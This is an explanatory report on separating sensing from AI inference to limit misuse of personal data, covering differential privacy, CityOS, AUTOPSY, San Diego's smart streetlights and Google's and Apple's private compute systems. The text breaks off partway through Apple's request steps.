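# Separating data collection from AI inference as a safeguard against misuse

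## What it means to separate sensing from inference

Sensing is collecting raw data about people and places, through cameras, microphones, phones or medical record systems. Inference is using AI models to draw conclusions from that data, such as an identity, a count, a diagnosis or a prediction. When one organisation does both in one system, anyone who can run a model there can usually run it on any data the sensors have recorded. Separation is a technical or organisational boundary that stops whoever runs the inference from freely accessing the raw data. People propose it as a safeguard because it limits the data available to a misused model and makes data gathered for one purpose harder to use for another.

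A city might install a camera over a pedestrian crossing so that its traffic planners can count how many people cross each hour. The camera's video runs at 4 megabits a second, or 14.4 billion bits an hour. The planners need only the hourly count, which fits in 10 bits if it never exceeds 1,023. Those 10 bits are less than a billionth of the data the camera collects in that hour.

If a camera streams everything to a city server that does the counting, the server also receives footage of faces, number plates, limps, pushchairs, who walked with whom and who went into the clinic. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this the bundling problem and uses surveillance video as one example. To show whether a suspect was in a certain place, somebody has to hand over footage full of irrelevant and possibly invasive detail. The paper also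 describes the copy problem, which is that whoever shares information usually has no further technical control over how the recipient uses it.

If the counting moves into the camera, a small processor there counts heads, overwrites the video as it goes, and sends a 10-bit total at the end of the hour. A face-recognition model on the city server then has no faces to search, and a thief who copies the server gets only the counts. But the camera still films the whole street, and whoever can update its software can make it send video again. The counts can also reveal what a particular person is doing. On a street where only one resident works nights, a count of one at four in the morning is close to a record of that resident's movements.

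### Four places to put the boundary

When a camera does the counting itself, the boundary is at the sensor, which releases only results. *Materiality and Risk in the Age of Pervasive AI Sensors* (Stewart, Moss and colleagues, 2024) describes "TinyML" sensors, whose machine-learning model is small enough to run on the sensor's own microcontroller. These sensors usually transmit only what their task needs, such as whether a person is standing in front of them. The AI-connected sensors of the 2010s sent their full data streams to central storage, at least temporarily, where the data could be put to many later uses. The drawback of processing data on the sensor is that someone must decide in advance what to measure. If the planners decide next year that they also want to count cyclists, they cannot count the ones who have already passed.

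A hospital cannot work that way, because it needs its complete records. Instead, researchers can send it a program, which the hospital runs on its own machines, returning only the answer. Trask and colleagues give the examples of calculating the mean weight of newborns in a city and testing a researcher's neural network on a hospital's MRI scans. The raw data still exists, and the protection depends on which results the hospital releases, because a submitted program could return every record in full.

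Some models are too large to run on a camera or a phone, so the device has to send its data to a remote machine. That machine is meant to receive the input encrypted, compute an answer, return it, and erase the input. Without further evidence, the user has only the company's promise that this happens. Two technologies can strengthen that promise. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents should be unreadable even to the machine's owner. Remote attestation lets an outsider check cryptographic proof of which software a machine is running. Attestation only identifies the software, so somebody still has to read the code to confirm that it erases the input.

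The boundary can also be at publication. A statistics office, for example, holds complete records and publishes only totals, with random noise added. This protects people in the data from readers of the tables, but not from the office's own staff, who can still see everything. Designers can combine these arrangements, so the crossing camera could count on the device and add noise to the count before sending it.

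In a single shared system, by contrast, the video is stored on a server, and an administrator sets the permissions so that planners can run the head counter and nobody can run face recognition. That may work well for years, but an administrator can change the setting in a minute. Lifting the permission also opens the whole archive to face recognition, whereas reprogramming a counting camera yields video only from that day on. *CityOS* (Cavicchioli, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a software design for city sensors, keeps raw data only briefly so that a break-in exposes little of the past.

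A written rule may never be built into software, as permissions are. Borovits, Tamburri and Van Den Heuvel (2026), in *Privacy Engineering*, reviewed 90 studies from 2018 to 2025 on how engineers turn data-protection rules into working systems. None of the 90 focused primarily on limiting the purposes of data together with collecting less of it. They also cite a large-scale analysis of mobile apps that found widespread mismatches between companies' stated policies and what their code did. Still, separation differs from these safeguards in degree, because a boundary that one administrator can remove with one software update is not far from a permission.

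### Function creep, capability misuse and the purpose rule

The city might use its archive of crossing footage to count pedestrians, then to study a dangerous junction, then to settle insurance claims, then to find people who dump rubbish. After a few years it would have a general surveillance system that nobody proposed. This is function creep, the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes other than the original one. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a shift in what a data-processing system is properly for that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Each new use looks like a modest extension, but together they produce a different kind of system, which people should have debated.

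An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems because the possibility of adding functions is one of their core features. It also argues that the risk exists whenever anybody holds the data. If so, a promise about future use is weak protection, and it is better to hold less data.

Capability misuse is the use of a model's abilities, such as recognising faces or searching video, for a harmful or unauthorised purpose. It can happen without any drift, as when an employee uses the model once to look up a former partner.

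The main legal defence against function creep is purpose limitation, the rule that organisations may not use data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which they collected it. Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out this rule and requires the original purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate". Further processing for archiving in the public interest, for scientific or historical research or for statistics does not count as incompatible, subject to the safeguards in Article 89(1). A city that filmed the crossing to investigate accidents could therefore probably reuse the footage for pedestrian statistics, but selling it to an insurer would be much harder to defend.

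The European Commission has proposed making this allowance more generous. Research and statistical reuse would count as compatible without the case-by-case test in Article 6(4), which weighs factors such as the link between the old purpose and the new one. *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm William Fry, shows the proposed wording beside the current text. The proposal is not yet law. The governments of the member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations between the EU institutions would follow.

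Britain has already reworded its version of the purpose limitation rule. Under section 71 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, new uses of personal data must be compatible with the purposes for which the organisation in charge of the data collected it, "whether from the data subject or otherwise". Read literally, this means a buyer's use of data is tested against the buyer's own purposes for acquiring it, although the seller's decision to pass the data on must still be compatible with the seller's purposes.

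The purpose rule leaves the data where it is and forbids some uses of it. Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, argue that contracts and notices cannot enforce the rule for AI services, because a purpose such as "assist the user" can cover nearly any use. They want engineers to build the purpose into the system by setting which data sets an AI agent can retrieve, which tools it can call and whether data can move between contexts.

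### The norms of the street

Purpose is only one feature of a flow of information. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity adds others, and holds that a flow is proper when it fits the norms of the social setting it came from. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, specifies a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality or a warrant). An account of a flow that omits one of them is ambiguous. Filling in the parameters for the crossing shows how much defenders of street cameras leave out when they answer complaints, as they often do, by saying that people in public are visible to anyone passing by.

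| Parameter | A passer-by looks | The city archives the video | Only the hourly count leaves the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The pedestrian, by being there | The camera's operator | The camera's operator |
| Recipient | Another person on the street | Anyone with access to the archive | Traffic planners |
| Subject | One pedestrian | Every pedestrian, individually | The hour's pedestrians as a group |
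| Type of information | A glimpse of face and clothes | Face, gait, companions and times, on record | A number from 0 to 1,023 |
| Transmission principle | Reciprocity: each can see the other | One-way recording | One-way counting for traffic planning |

Nissenbaum singles out the loss of reciprocity, since people on camera can no longer see who is watching them. The count also lacks reciprocity. It may still be acceptable, but deciding that under contextual integrity requires weighing the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting.

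Nissenbaum acknowledges that inference strains the theory. Analysts infer higher-order data from lower-order data, along what Nissenbaum calls a data chain. The American retailer Target, for example, used purchase records to identify customers who were pregnant. Companies tend to assume that if they hold purchase records legitimately, they may also use them to infer pregnancy. Nissenbaum rejects this because the norms for data about toiletry purchases do not settle the norms for data about pregnancy. What those purchases reveal can also be a reason to tighten the rules on them. Raw signals are at the bottom of the chain. No norm applies to a pattern of pixels until a person or a model recognizes it as somebody's face, which is a good reason to care about who is allowed to interpret it.

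### Input privacy and output privacy

Trask and colleagues use contextual integrity to judge which information flows are desirable, and ask how to enforce them. They say a system has structured transparency to the extent that it meets standards, set in advance, for who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. One component, input privacy, is the ability to process information without seeing it. Another, output privacy, means that whoever receives the result cannot work back from it to the inputs. In their example of a letter, the envelope provides input privacy by keeping the postal service from reading the contents, and output privacy depends on whether the recipient can deduce from the page something the writer meant to leave out.

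*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) defines input privacy as processing information "without gaining interpretable access to it", and lists on-device analysis and secure enclaves among the tools for it. The word "interpretable" matters for enclaves because the machine's owner physically has the data, but in a form the owner should not be able to read.

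The four boundaries differ in how much input and output privacy they provide. A camera that sends only counts gives input privacy against everyone downstream, and the coarser the count, the more output privacy it gives. Sending code to a hospital gives input privacy against the researcher, but output privacy only if the hospital inspects the answers. A remote model that keeps nothing is meant to give input privacy against the company running it. Output privacy matters less in this case because the answer often returns to the person whose data went in. Noisy statistics give output privacy but, by themselves, no input privacy against the office that compiles them.

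Hiding the input also makes the output harder to trust, because planners who never see the video cannot tell whether the counter is miscounting people in wheelchairs. Trask and colleagues therefore add input verification, which lets a recipient check where data came from, and output verification, which lets them check how a system processed it. Remote attestation supports output verification.

### What ten bits can and cannot reveal

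For the camera that sends only a count, information theory sets a limit that holds however good the model is. Write *X* for everything that happened in front of the lens, *Y* for the count, and *Z* for whatever anyone later computes from *Y*. The mutual information *I(X;Y)* measures, in bits, how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y) \le H(Y) \le 10 \text{ bits},$$

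where *H(Y)* is the entropy of the count, roughly the average number of bits needed to record it. The left-hand step is the data-processing inequality. The proof is short. Expanding the information that *Y* and *Z* jointly carry about *X* in two ways gives

$$I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y).$$

The last term is zero, because *Z* adds nothing about *X* to someone who already knows *Y*. The second term cannot be negative, so *I(X;Z)* is at most *I(X;Y)*.

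If only *Y* leaves the sensor, no analysis of *Y* alone, even by a future model, can reveal more about *X* than *Y* contains. Blurring faces gives no comparable guarantee. Cavicchioli and colleagues note that gait, body shape, clothing and patterns of time and place often identify people anyway, and a blurred video still has billions of bits that can carry this information.

The limit on what *Y* can reveal is reassuring only if analysts have *Y* alone. They also have other information, *W*, such as an electoral roll, a rota or a neighbour's gossip. The limit then applies to *Y* and *W* together, which can reveal far more jointly than separately. In the extreme case, let *X* be a yes-or-no secret, *W* a coin toss, and *Y* a note of whether the two match. Neither *Y* nor *W* reveals anything about *X* by itself, but together they reveal it completely. Nissenbaum retells a story of Ruth Gavison's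 with the same structure. A priest mentions at a party that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then arrives and says he was the first person to confess to the priest, so anyone who heard both remarks can infer that he admitted to the murder.

A camera that sends head counts at ten bits an hour sends 40 bits in four hours, more than the 33 needed to give every living person a separate number. Head counts are a very poor way to identify people, so this comparison doesn't estimate the actual risk, but it shows that a small output is not automatically harmless. With enough published totals, an analyst can sometimes reconstruct the records behind them.

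### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006, and it deals with outside information directly. Let *M* be a randomised procedure that turns a data set into a published result, and let *D* and *D′* be any two data sets that differ only in one person's data. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

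$$\Pr(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr(M(D') \in S).$$

Under differential privacy, adding or removing any one person's data can change the probability of any published result only by a limited factor, which depends on ε. The factor is about 1.11 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1. When ε is 10, it is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit at all. An operator who advertises differential privacy without publishing ε has therefore promised very little.

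If each person at the crossing is counted at most once an hour, one person changes the hourly total by at most 1. The standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average. That error matters little in a rush-hour total of 600, but at four in the morning it hides whether a lone night worker crossed. If one person could be counted up to five times an hour, the same protection would need five times the noise.

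The guarantee holds whatever else the analyst knows, because it compares the result with the one the same analyst would probably have seen without that person's data. It does not stop people from learning general facts. If the counts show that the street empties at midnight, a burglar can use that, whether or not any particular resident was in the data. Each further release weakens the guarantee by disclosing a little more, so designers set a privacy budget, the total disclosure about one person that the system permits.

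### Whom the boundary restrains

The boundary between sensing and inference is meant to keep out different parties in different systems, and four parties matter. An outside attacker breaks in. An app developer writes software that uses the sensor's data with permission. The operator is the company or public body that runs the system and could change its design. The state can use the law to compel any of the others.

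CityOS is unusually explicit about what it trusts and which threats it covers. A trusted computer at each location sits between the sensors and the applications. The designers do not trust app developers, so the system runs each application in isolation and restricts what it can observe or export. They accept that an attacker may temporarily take over some locations, and they limit the damage by storing little data, but they offer no defence against a skilled attacker who stays. Where a single operator runs every location, they rely on policy to stop it from pooling the data outside the system. Broad government surveillance is outside their scope.

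The operator usually builds the boundary between sensing and inference and keeps the means to alter it. Trask and colleagues use the term "flow governance" for who has authority to modify a flow, and they mention safe-deposit boxes that need several keys. A boundary restrains its operator in a similar way only if changing it requires someone else's approval, or if outsiders would at least notice the change. Against the state, a boundary mostly protects against demands for past data. A court order for last month's video produces nothing if the camera never kept any, but whether the state can order recording to start tomorrow depends on the law.

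Separation limits the data a model can reach, but not what the model can do. A face recogniser cut off from the crossing camera still works as well as before on holiday photographs, a shop's own video or any feed that somebody later connects to it. People can also be harmed without any breach of the separation. Trask and colleagues imagine a malevolent actor who trains an algorithm on users' online activity without exposing that data, applies differential privacy to the results, and then uses the insights to manipulate those same users. Because no private record leaks, only a judgment about the system's purpose, made before anyone builds it, could have ruled this out.

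## City cameras and cars: apps that never receive the raw feed

CityOS, which researchers at Columbia and Rutgers released in May 2026, lets apps process video from city cameras without their developers ever receiving it. Cavicchioli and colleagues explain it with the example of an organisation that wants to make a road junction safer. The organisation wants to use its existing cameras to warn pedestrians when a car is about to hit them, count the people and vehicles that pass each hour, and learn how people walk between neighbourhoods. The easiest way to do this would be to stream all the video to a central server, store it, and run everything there. CityOS instead runs on a small computer at the junction, called a node, and the apps process the video there.

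The designers took the idea from web browsers. Advertisers wanted to know whether someone who saw an advert on one site bought the product on another. Browsers offered no safe way to find out, so the industry used tracking cookies, then other workarounds when some browsers blocked them. Cavicchioli and colleagues think cities will repeat this pattern unless developers get a proper interface before central collection becomes routine.

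CityOS offers three levels of access, and the more of the city an app can cover, the less detail may leave the node:

| Level of access | What the app can use | What may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Live, on the spot | The last few seconds or minutes at one junction | Results for devices nearby |
| One place over time | Counts and sums at one junction | Totals with random noise added |
| Citywide | Reports from people's own phones | Noisy totals across many phones |

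### Live alerts and the containers that hold them

The collision app needs at least two seconds of video, because one frame cannot show whether a car and a pedestrian are on course to collide. CityOS runs the app in a container, a sealed environment with no network connection and no permanent storage, and destroys the container and its memory after a time limit. The designers expect the limit to be between a few seconds and a few minutes. Before time runs out, CityOS starts a replacement, feeds it the same frames, and switches over once the replacement has enough video. The app runs continuously but can never use video older than the limit.

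Everything that leaves the node passes through the output controller, which picks the route according to the level of data access used to produce the result. Collision alerts go only to nearby speakers and phones. The suggested transmitter is a small private 5G unit on the lamp post, with a range of roughly 100 to 300 metres. An administrator can let a result travel further, for example so that a parking app can tell drivers about spaces one junction ahead, but must limit how many junctions it crosses. By default, live apps work from boxes drawn around people and vehicles, with temporary tracking numbers, instead of the video.

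Anyone standing nearby can still record what the node broadcasts and upload it. A dishonest developer could also hide a signal in ordinary alerts, for instance by altering the warning slightly whenever a particular person walks past. Cavicchioli and colleagues concede that this would be hard to detect by purely technical means. Wiping the containers limits how much past data such a developer can collect, and the short radio range limits collection to one place at a time.

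The designers tested those limits in a simulation of Midtown Manhattan, with about 540 intersections and synthetic traffic. A spy in a car visited about 147 intersections in an hour, copying everything each node still held. The spy captured 0.95% of all the time people spent at the intersections when containers lasted five minutes, and 0.11% when they lasted 30 seconds. A device hidden in Times Square captured about 0.1% however long the containers lasted. A popular app that forwarded broadcasts from thousands of phones would capture far more than a lone spy. The designers rely on regulation to prevent this, and assume that most phones do not run such software.

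### What the hourly counts cost

The hourly count requires keeping data for more than a few minutes, so CityOS computes it with its own detection software instead of the developer's code. The software counts people and vehicles, limits how much each can add to the total, and adds noise. Only the noisy total goes to the developer's server. Each release has its own ε, and these add up for anyone whose presence affects several releases.

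Suppose the node publishes 24 hourly counts a day at ε = 0.1 each. Somebody who crosses once affects one count. Somebody who sleeps rough at the junction and is there for all 24 hours affects every count, so the factor of 1.11 that limits a single release grows to about 11:

$$24 \times 0.1 = 2.4, \qquad e^{2.4} \approx 11.$$

An observer who started with even odds on whether this person had been there all day or not at all could, in the worst case, become 92% sure of the answer. After a week the sum is 16.8 and the factor is about 20 million, which is practically no protection. People who are least able to avoid the street lose their protection fastest.

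CityOS calculates a higher privacy loss than this plain sum. Adding 24 noisy hourly counts to get a daily total also adds up their noise, so the simplest version of the system also publishes noisy totals for longer blocks of 2, 4, 8 hours and so on, plus one more to bridge the gap between containers. If a container lasts 32 hours, each hour's data can enter seven releases. At 0.1 per release, that comes to 0.7 an hour, and our rough sleeper reaches 16.8 in a day instead of a week. To keep the daily figure at 2.4, an operator would have to add seven times as much noise to each release. The prototype uses a more efficient noise scheme, but reducing the privacy loss still requires more noise.

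The node continuously broadcasts the current charge. A CityOS app on a passer-by's phone adds up the charges from every equipped place its owner visits and shows the running total. The total informs people but does not protect them, because the node keeps publishing at the same rate however high anyone's total gets. The node also counts people who carry no phone and therefore can't see their total.

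It is also hard to decide how much one person can add to a count. A website can cap what each account contributes, but people on a street have no accounts. CityOS gives each person a tracking number that expires after some minutes. When the tracker loses someone behind a bus, it may give them a new number and count them twice. Cavicchioli and colleagues' tracker matched 191 pedestrians in four benchmark videos. It gave 56.5% of them exactly one number and the others up to nine.

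They therefore set the noise as if one person might be counted nine times. With simple Laplace noise and ε = 0.1, a count would be off by 90 on average, compared with 10 for a perfect tracker. They acknowledge that this guarantee is empirical. It also looks fragile to me because the clips lasted 17 to 35 seconds, while a tracking period lasts minutes, so somebody who loiters could be assigned more than nine tracking numbers. Their appendix partly acknowledges this.

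CityOS has a stricter mode for apps that cannot use its own detector. This mode allows for the possibility that an entire count comes from one person, so it doesn't require trusting the tracker, but it must add enough noise to hide, say, 100 people.

### Flows measured on people's own phones

To learn how people walk between neighbourhoods, the organisation would normally have to recognise the same person at several junctions. CityOS gives that job to the phone. Nodes at the edge of an area broadcast a task, such as recording when the phone enters and reporting how long it stayed when it leaves. The phone stores these records and sends an encrypted report. A protected aggregation service combines reports from many phones and releases only totals with added noise.

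Each phone has its own budget, for example a weekly one, and sends encrypted blanks once the budget is used up. This is stronger than the arrangement for hourly counts because the person's own device enforces the limit. The design borrows its privacy argument from a draft web standard for measuring advertising. Cavicchioli and colleagues have not yet proved that the argument applies to streets, and they call their current version of it intuitive.

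A phone also has to check whether a task applies to its owner. If the planners want only cyclists, the node broadcasts the boxes it has drawn around cyclists, and the phone compares the boxes' movement with its own motion sensor readings to see whether one of them contains its owner.

### What the tests measured

The team wrote about 7,000 lines of code and built prototype apps for every level of access. But most of the tests measured the system underlying the apps, using recorded or simulated data. In the table, an error of 0.1 means that results typically differ from the true value by about 10%.

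| Prototype | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, which the street apps depend on | 38 minutes of junction video at 30 frames a second | Almost no lost frames on a desktop graphics card if containers last at least 10 seconds; about 17% lost on a computer suited to the street |
| Collision alerts | Eavesdropping on live results in general | No figure for missed or false alerts |
| Parking | No separate test | No figure for live spaces or forecasts |
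| Traffic dashboard | 30 days of bicycle counts from New York's Williamsburg Bridge | At ε = 1, error of 2.77 for hourly counts, 0.29 for six hours and 0.08 for twelve |
| Subway routes | 29.2 million recorded trips on the Hangzhou metro | With a weekly budget of 5, error of 0.083 for weekly totals and 0.13 for daily ones |

The missing figures for collision alerts matter most because a late warning can be fatal. At 25 frames a second, a car doing 13.4 metres a second moves about half a metre between frames, so losing 17% of frames would do little harm if they were evenly spread, but an average does not show whether they were.

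The dashboard results are a problem for the running example, which needs hourly counts. An error of 2.77 means that the published count is typically off by nearly three times the true count, even at ε = 1. At the worked budget of ε = 0.1, the noise is ten times larger, and even six-hour totals have an error of 2.84. Part of the error comes from low counts, since the same noise would matter less in a busier place. At a quiet junction, planners using CityOS have to choose between frequent counts and strict privacy.

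The metro figures look better because a budget of 5 covers ten trips, and 93% of riders made no more than ten a week. Hourly totals had an error of 0.32 even with no budget limit, since the average route had only about nine trips an hour.

Those figures assume that every phone correctly detects when its owner has left the system. When the team added detection mistakes, the error rose to as much as 0.49 for phones that scored 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and to 2.14 for phones that scored 0.5. The team expects to do well because its software tells walking from cycling and driving almost perfectly. But under its design, telling an entry from an exit may require matching the phone to a bounding box in the camera footage, a step that scored 0.72.

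### Who could undo it

CityOS draws its boundary between the node and everything outside it, so the whole scheme depends on the node. Cavicchioli and colleagues describe nodes as "trusted runtimes". They leave government surveillance out of scope, including surveillance by anybody who can tap many nodes or compel broad access to them. They claim only that CityOS can keep tracking and central collection from becoming the default.

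The operator installs the software and sets the time limits. CityOS's own services may hold data much longer than the apps can, on the order of days, so someone who stole a node or got a court order for its data could obtain up to that much. An operator that wanted the video could replace CityOS, and a passer-by would have little chance of noticing, because the broadcast that reports the node's behaviour comes from the node itself. CityOS is still a research prototype, so nobody has yet seen how a city would respond when its police first ask for data.

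### Cars that answer questions about their own data

Cars raise the same problem, but more companies want the data. Insurers want to know how the car is driven, mapping services want its position, and manufacturers want recordings to test automated driving. Drivers cannot switch off a car's location sensors as easily as a phone's. *AUTOPSY* (Pape, Bkakria et al., 2025) describes a Franco-German project that put a component called the privacy manager between a car's sensors and its apps.

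Every app comes with a manifest, a file that lists the data it needs, how precise the data must be and which protections it can work with. The privacy manager reads the manifest and sets rules for each type of data. It can work in four ways:

- The app reads the data directly.
- The manager applies a protection, such as noise, to the data first.
- The manager computes an answer from the raw data and hands over only the answer.
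- The manager combines a computation with a protection.

An insurer's app might then receive a driving score without the record of every trip used to calculate it. But the list also includes direct access, so the manager separates sensing from inference only where the rules require it.

The project's demonstrator is an app that finds nearby restaurants or fuel stations. The manager adds noise to the car's position, and the app searches around the false position. The screen shows the driver both positions and how much each new search reveals about the car's route. Pape and colleagues conclude that this balances privacy and usefulness well, but they give no figures for how much worse the search results become.

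The protections ran faster than the team expected, on a processor that is powerful by car standards. In platooning, however, where cars follow a leader automatically, encrypting the acceleration commands took so much computation that it threatened the stability of the convoy. The team added a faster type of encryption, but it reveals the order of the cars and therefore part of each car's position.

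### After decryption

Some services need the data itself, rather than an answer computed from it. For these, the project uses attribute-based encryption, which encrypts data under a condition instead of for a named recipient. A car could encrypt its position so that only a key marked "approved for route planning" can decrypt it. The car uploads the encrypted data to storage servers, and apps with identical needs can share one copy. Neither someone who breaks into the servers nor a company without a matching key can read the data.

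The encryption does not stop a company with the right key from reusing data it has decrypted. Once the route planner has decrypted a position, it holds an ordinary copy that it can sell or feed to another model. Pape and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme works only if the recipient is at least "semi-honest", meaning that it follows the rules even if it is curious, and that preventing reuse by technical means would take sophisticated watermarking or digital rights management. They have not solved revocation either, because a driver who withdraws permission cannot take back data that a company already has.

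The car adds noise before encrypting the data, so the noise remains after decryption. A company that breaks the purpose rule can therefore misuse only a blurred position. A long run of blurred positions can still reveal something about a route, but the noise is the part of the design that does not depend on anyone's good faith. An answer computed in the car has the same advantage, since the company never holds the trip record that it might otherwise reuse.

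Pape and colleagues have a trusted third party issue the keys, and they warn that this role may make it legally responsible for the data. In standard forms of attribute-based encryption, the key issuer can make a key that decrypts all the data. If the car's manufacturer issues the keys, the company best placed to misuse the data can decrypt it. Pape and colleagues defend the scheme as an improvement on current practice, and it clearly is one against outsiders and unapproved companies.

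### What it takes to bind data to a purpose

A review of 90 privacy-engineering studies by Borovits and colleagues suggests that the encryption lacks a check on each request for data. They found that purpose limits became effective when a system checked each request against policy rules and a record of where the data came from and what people had agreed to. Purpose limits stated only in a privacy policy or consent banner did not have this effect. Some consent systems for smart cities, for example, log the declared purpose and legal basis next to each flow of data so that an auditor can later compare them.

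This finding comes from comparing studies that mainly examined other questions, so it is better treated as a well-informed engineering judgment than as a measured effect. It does fit AUTOPSY, where the key checks the purpose only once, when the data is opened. After that, the purpose is only a label. A log of who opened what would help an investigator, but it wouldn't cover what happens on the company's own computers.

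CityOS avoids the problem by largely ignoring purpose. A developer can use a noisy hourly count for anything, including uses the city never anticipated, and the protection comes from how little the count reveals. The review similarly found that engineers mostly achieved data minimisation by choosing where to process the data and what to release, rather than by cleaning it up afterwards.

### San Diego and Toronto

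San Diego shows what happens without such a boundary. In 2016 its council backed a $30 million project with General Electric to refit thousands of streetlights with efficient bulbs and sensors for weather, traffic and parking. According to In These Times' *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of “Sustainability”*, the sensors included cameras, and most residents learned of the cameras only in 2019, from the press.

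The police also took well over a year to realise that the lights held cameras, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). The piece is a San Diego Union-Tribune history reposted by PANA, an immigrant-rights group that fought the cameras. In 2018 the police began using the footage to solve crimes, including a fatal shooting at a restaurant. The streetlights did turn images into traffic data, as the city had promised, but the images remained available for other uses. If the lights had counted cars and immediately overwritten the video, the police would have had no footage to use.

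Not all of these uses were harmful. The cameras recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a fleeing man outside a jail, and the footage later helped convict the deputy. But nobody had asked residents whether they wanted a police camera network, and protests grew. Cities Today reported that in September 2020 the mayor ordered the sensors and cameras turned off until the city had rules for them.

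San Diego introduced rules in 2022, and the city council and a privacy board must now review any surveillance technology before the police can use it, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). In 2023 the police asked for cameras and number-plate readers on 500 streetlights. The board advised against it, but the council approved both, by 7–2 and 6–3, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). San Diego Police Department's *SDPD Receives City Council Approval to Use Smart Streetlight* (2023) lists the purpose as to "investigate and solve crimes", where it had previously been parking. The rules did not keep the police from using the streetlights, but they made the police state what they wanted and put it to a vote.

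That vote did not last either, and on 16 November 2026 the council voted 7–0 to end the system. Several members changed their minds amid worries about privacy and police abuse, according to *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026). By noon the next day, all but two administrators in the police department had lost access.

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a new waterfront district full of sensors in Toronto but withdrew in May 2020, before any network was working. Cavicchioli and colleagues list the project among the high-profile ones that failed amid privacy concerns. The company blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic, so privacy was probably not the only cause. The best-known objection was about where identities should be removed from the data. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario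 who was advising the company, resigned in 2018 because it would not guarantee that every firm collecting data in the district would remove them at the sensor.

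## Phones and private clouds: processing personal data without keeping it

In Toronto, Cavoukian wanted every company to strip identities from its data at the sensor. That cannot work on a phone, because a phone always has the same owner and its most useful features depend on what that owner says, reads and types. Google and Apple therefore try to keep the data on the phone, and to send whatever the phone cannot handle to servers that delete the data after responding. They do this with three similarly named systems. Private Compute Core is a sealed area inside Android phones, Private Cloud Compute is Apple's server system, and Private AI Compute is Google's.

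### A sandbox without internet access

Google built Private Compute Core into Android 12 for features that need the microphone, the camera or the contents of the screen. Live Caption subtitles audio played on the phone, Now Playing identifies music in the room and shows the title on the lock screen, and Smart Reply suggests answers to messages. These features run in a sandbox, where a program can reach only what the system allows. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022), Google's technical description, explains that they have no permission to use the internet and can exchange data with only a short list of other components, such as contacts and the system's screen display.

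The features still need new models, so a separate program, Private Compute Services, does all their networking. Google publishes its source code. The program can download models from a fixed set that is the same for every user. It can also look things up in an online database without the server learning which entry the phone wanted. It also supports federated learning, in which phones compute improvements to a shared model from their own data. A cryptographic protocol combines the results from many phones, often thousands, before Google can read them.

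The simplest feature to follow from sensor to result is Screen attention, which keeps the screen lit while somebody is looking at it:

1. The owner turns the feature on. It is off by default.
2. When the screen is about to dim, the feature takes a view from the front camera through Android's standard camera interface.
3. A detector inside the sandbox checks whether the view contains a face.
4. The answer goes to the part of Android that controls the screen, which delays the dimming if there is a face.
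5. The image stays in memory briefly and then disappears. The feature never uses the network, and a new detector can arrive only with an app update.

Each check outputs one bit, compared with ten bits for the hourly count at the pedestrian crossing. Someone who collected the results of these checks for a month could learn when the owner tends to look at the phone, but not what the owner looks like.

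Smart Reply is harder to contain because its suggestions have to appear in the keyboard, which may come from another company. The sandbox draws the suggestions itself, in a window that the keyboard displays but cannot read until the owner taps one. The keyboard can still count the suggestions. If the list kept shrinking as the owner typed, a malicious keyboard could try different letters and work out the hidden text from the count, so filtering stops after a few keystrokes.

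Google could undo these protections, because the features are closed source and Google can update them separately from Android. Their permissions are harder to change quietly, because that requires an operating system update and anyone with standard developer tools can list the permissions on their own phone. The analytics are the weakest part, because the published code contains the rules for what Smart Reply may report, but closed code inside the sandbox enforces them. In 2022, Google invited outsiders to examine the system so that its own documentation would not be the only analysis. The technical description reports no attempt to break the system.

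By 2026 phones were also running small language models. Google's is Gemini Nano, which apps reach through a system service called AICore. Its documentation says the service isolates each request and keeps nothing afterwards, according to *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026), an audit based on documents revised as late as September.

Android enforces the sandbox's isolation, so an attacker who takes over Android can bypass it. On 7 October 2026 Google announced AISeal, a protected environment meant to keep personal data safe even after such an attack (ケータイ Watch, *グーグル、Android新AI保護「AISeal」発表 OS乗っ取り時もデータ保護*, 2026).

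### How Apple's servers answer without keeping the question

Some requests need a larger model than a phone can run. A messaging service can encrypt a message so that only the recipient can read it, but a model has to read the request to answer it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the design the company published in 2024, accepts this and tries to make the server the only place where anyone or anything can read the request. A request goes through these steps:

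1. The phone asks for servers. Its message carries no personal identifier, only a single-use token showing that it comes from a legitimate device. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
2. Apple's load balancer, which shares out the work, offers a small group of servers. It does not know who is asking, so it cannot steer a particular person to a particular machine.
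3. Each server presents an attestation of its software, signed with a key that belongs to its own secure enclave.
4. The phone compares the attestation with a public log of Apple's releases and encrypts the request so that only matching servers can decrypt it.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

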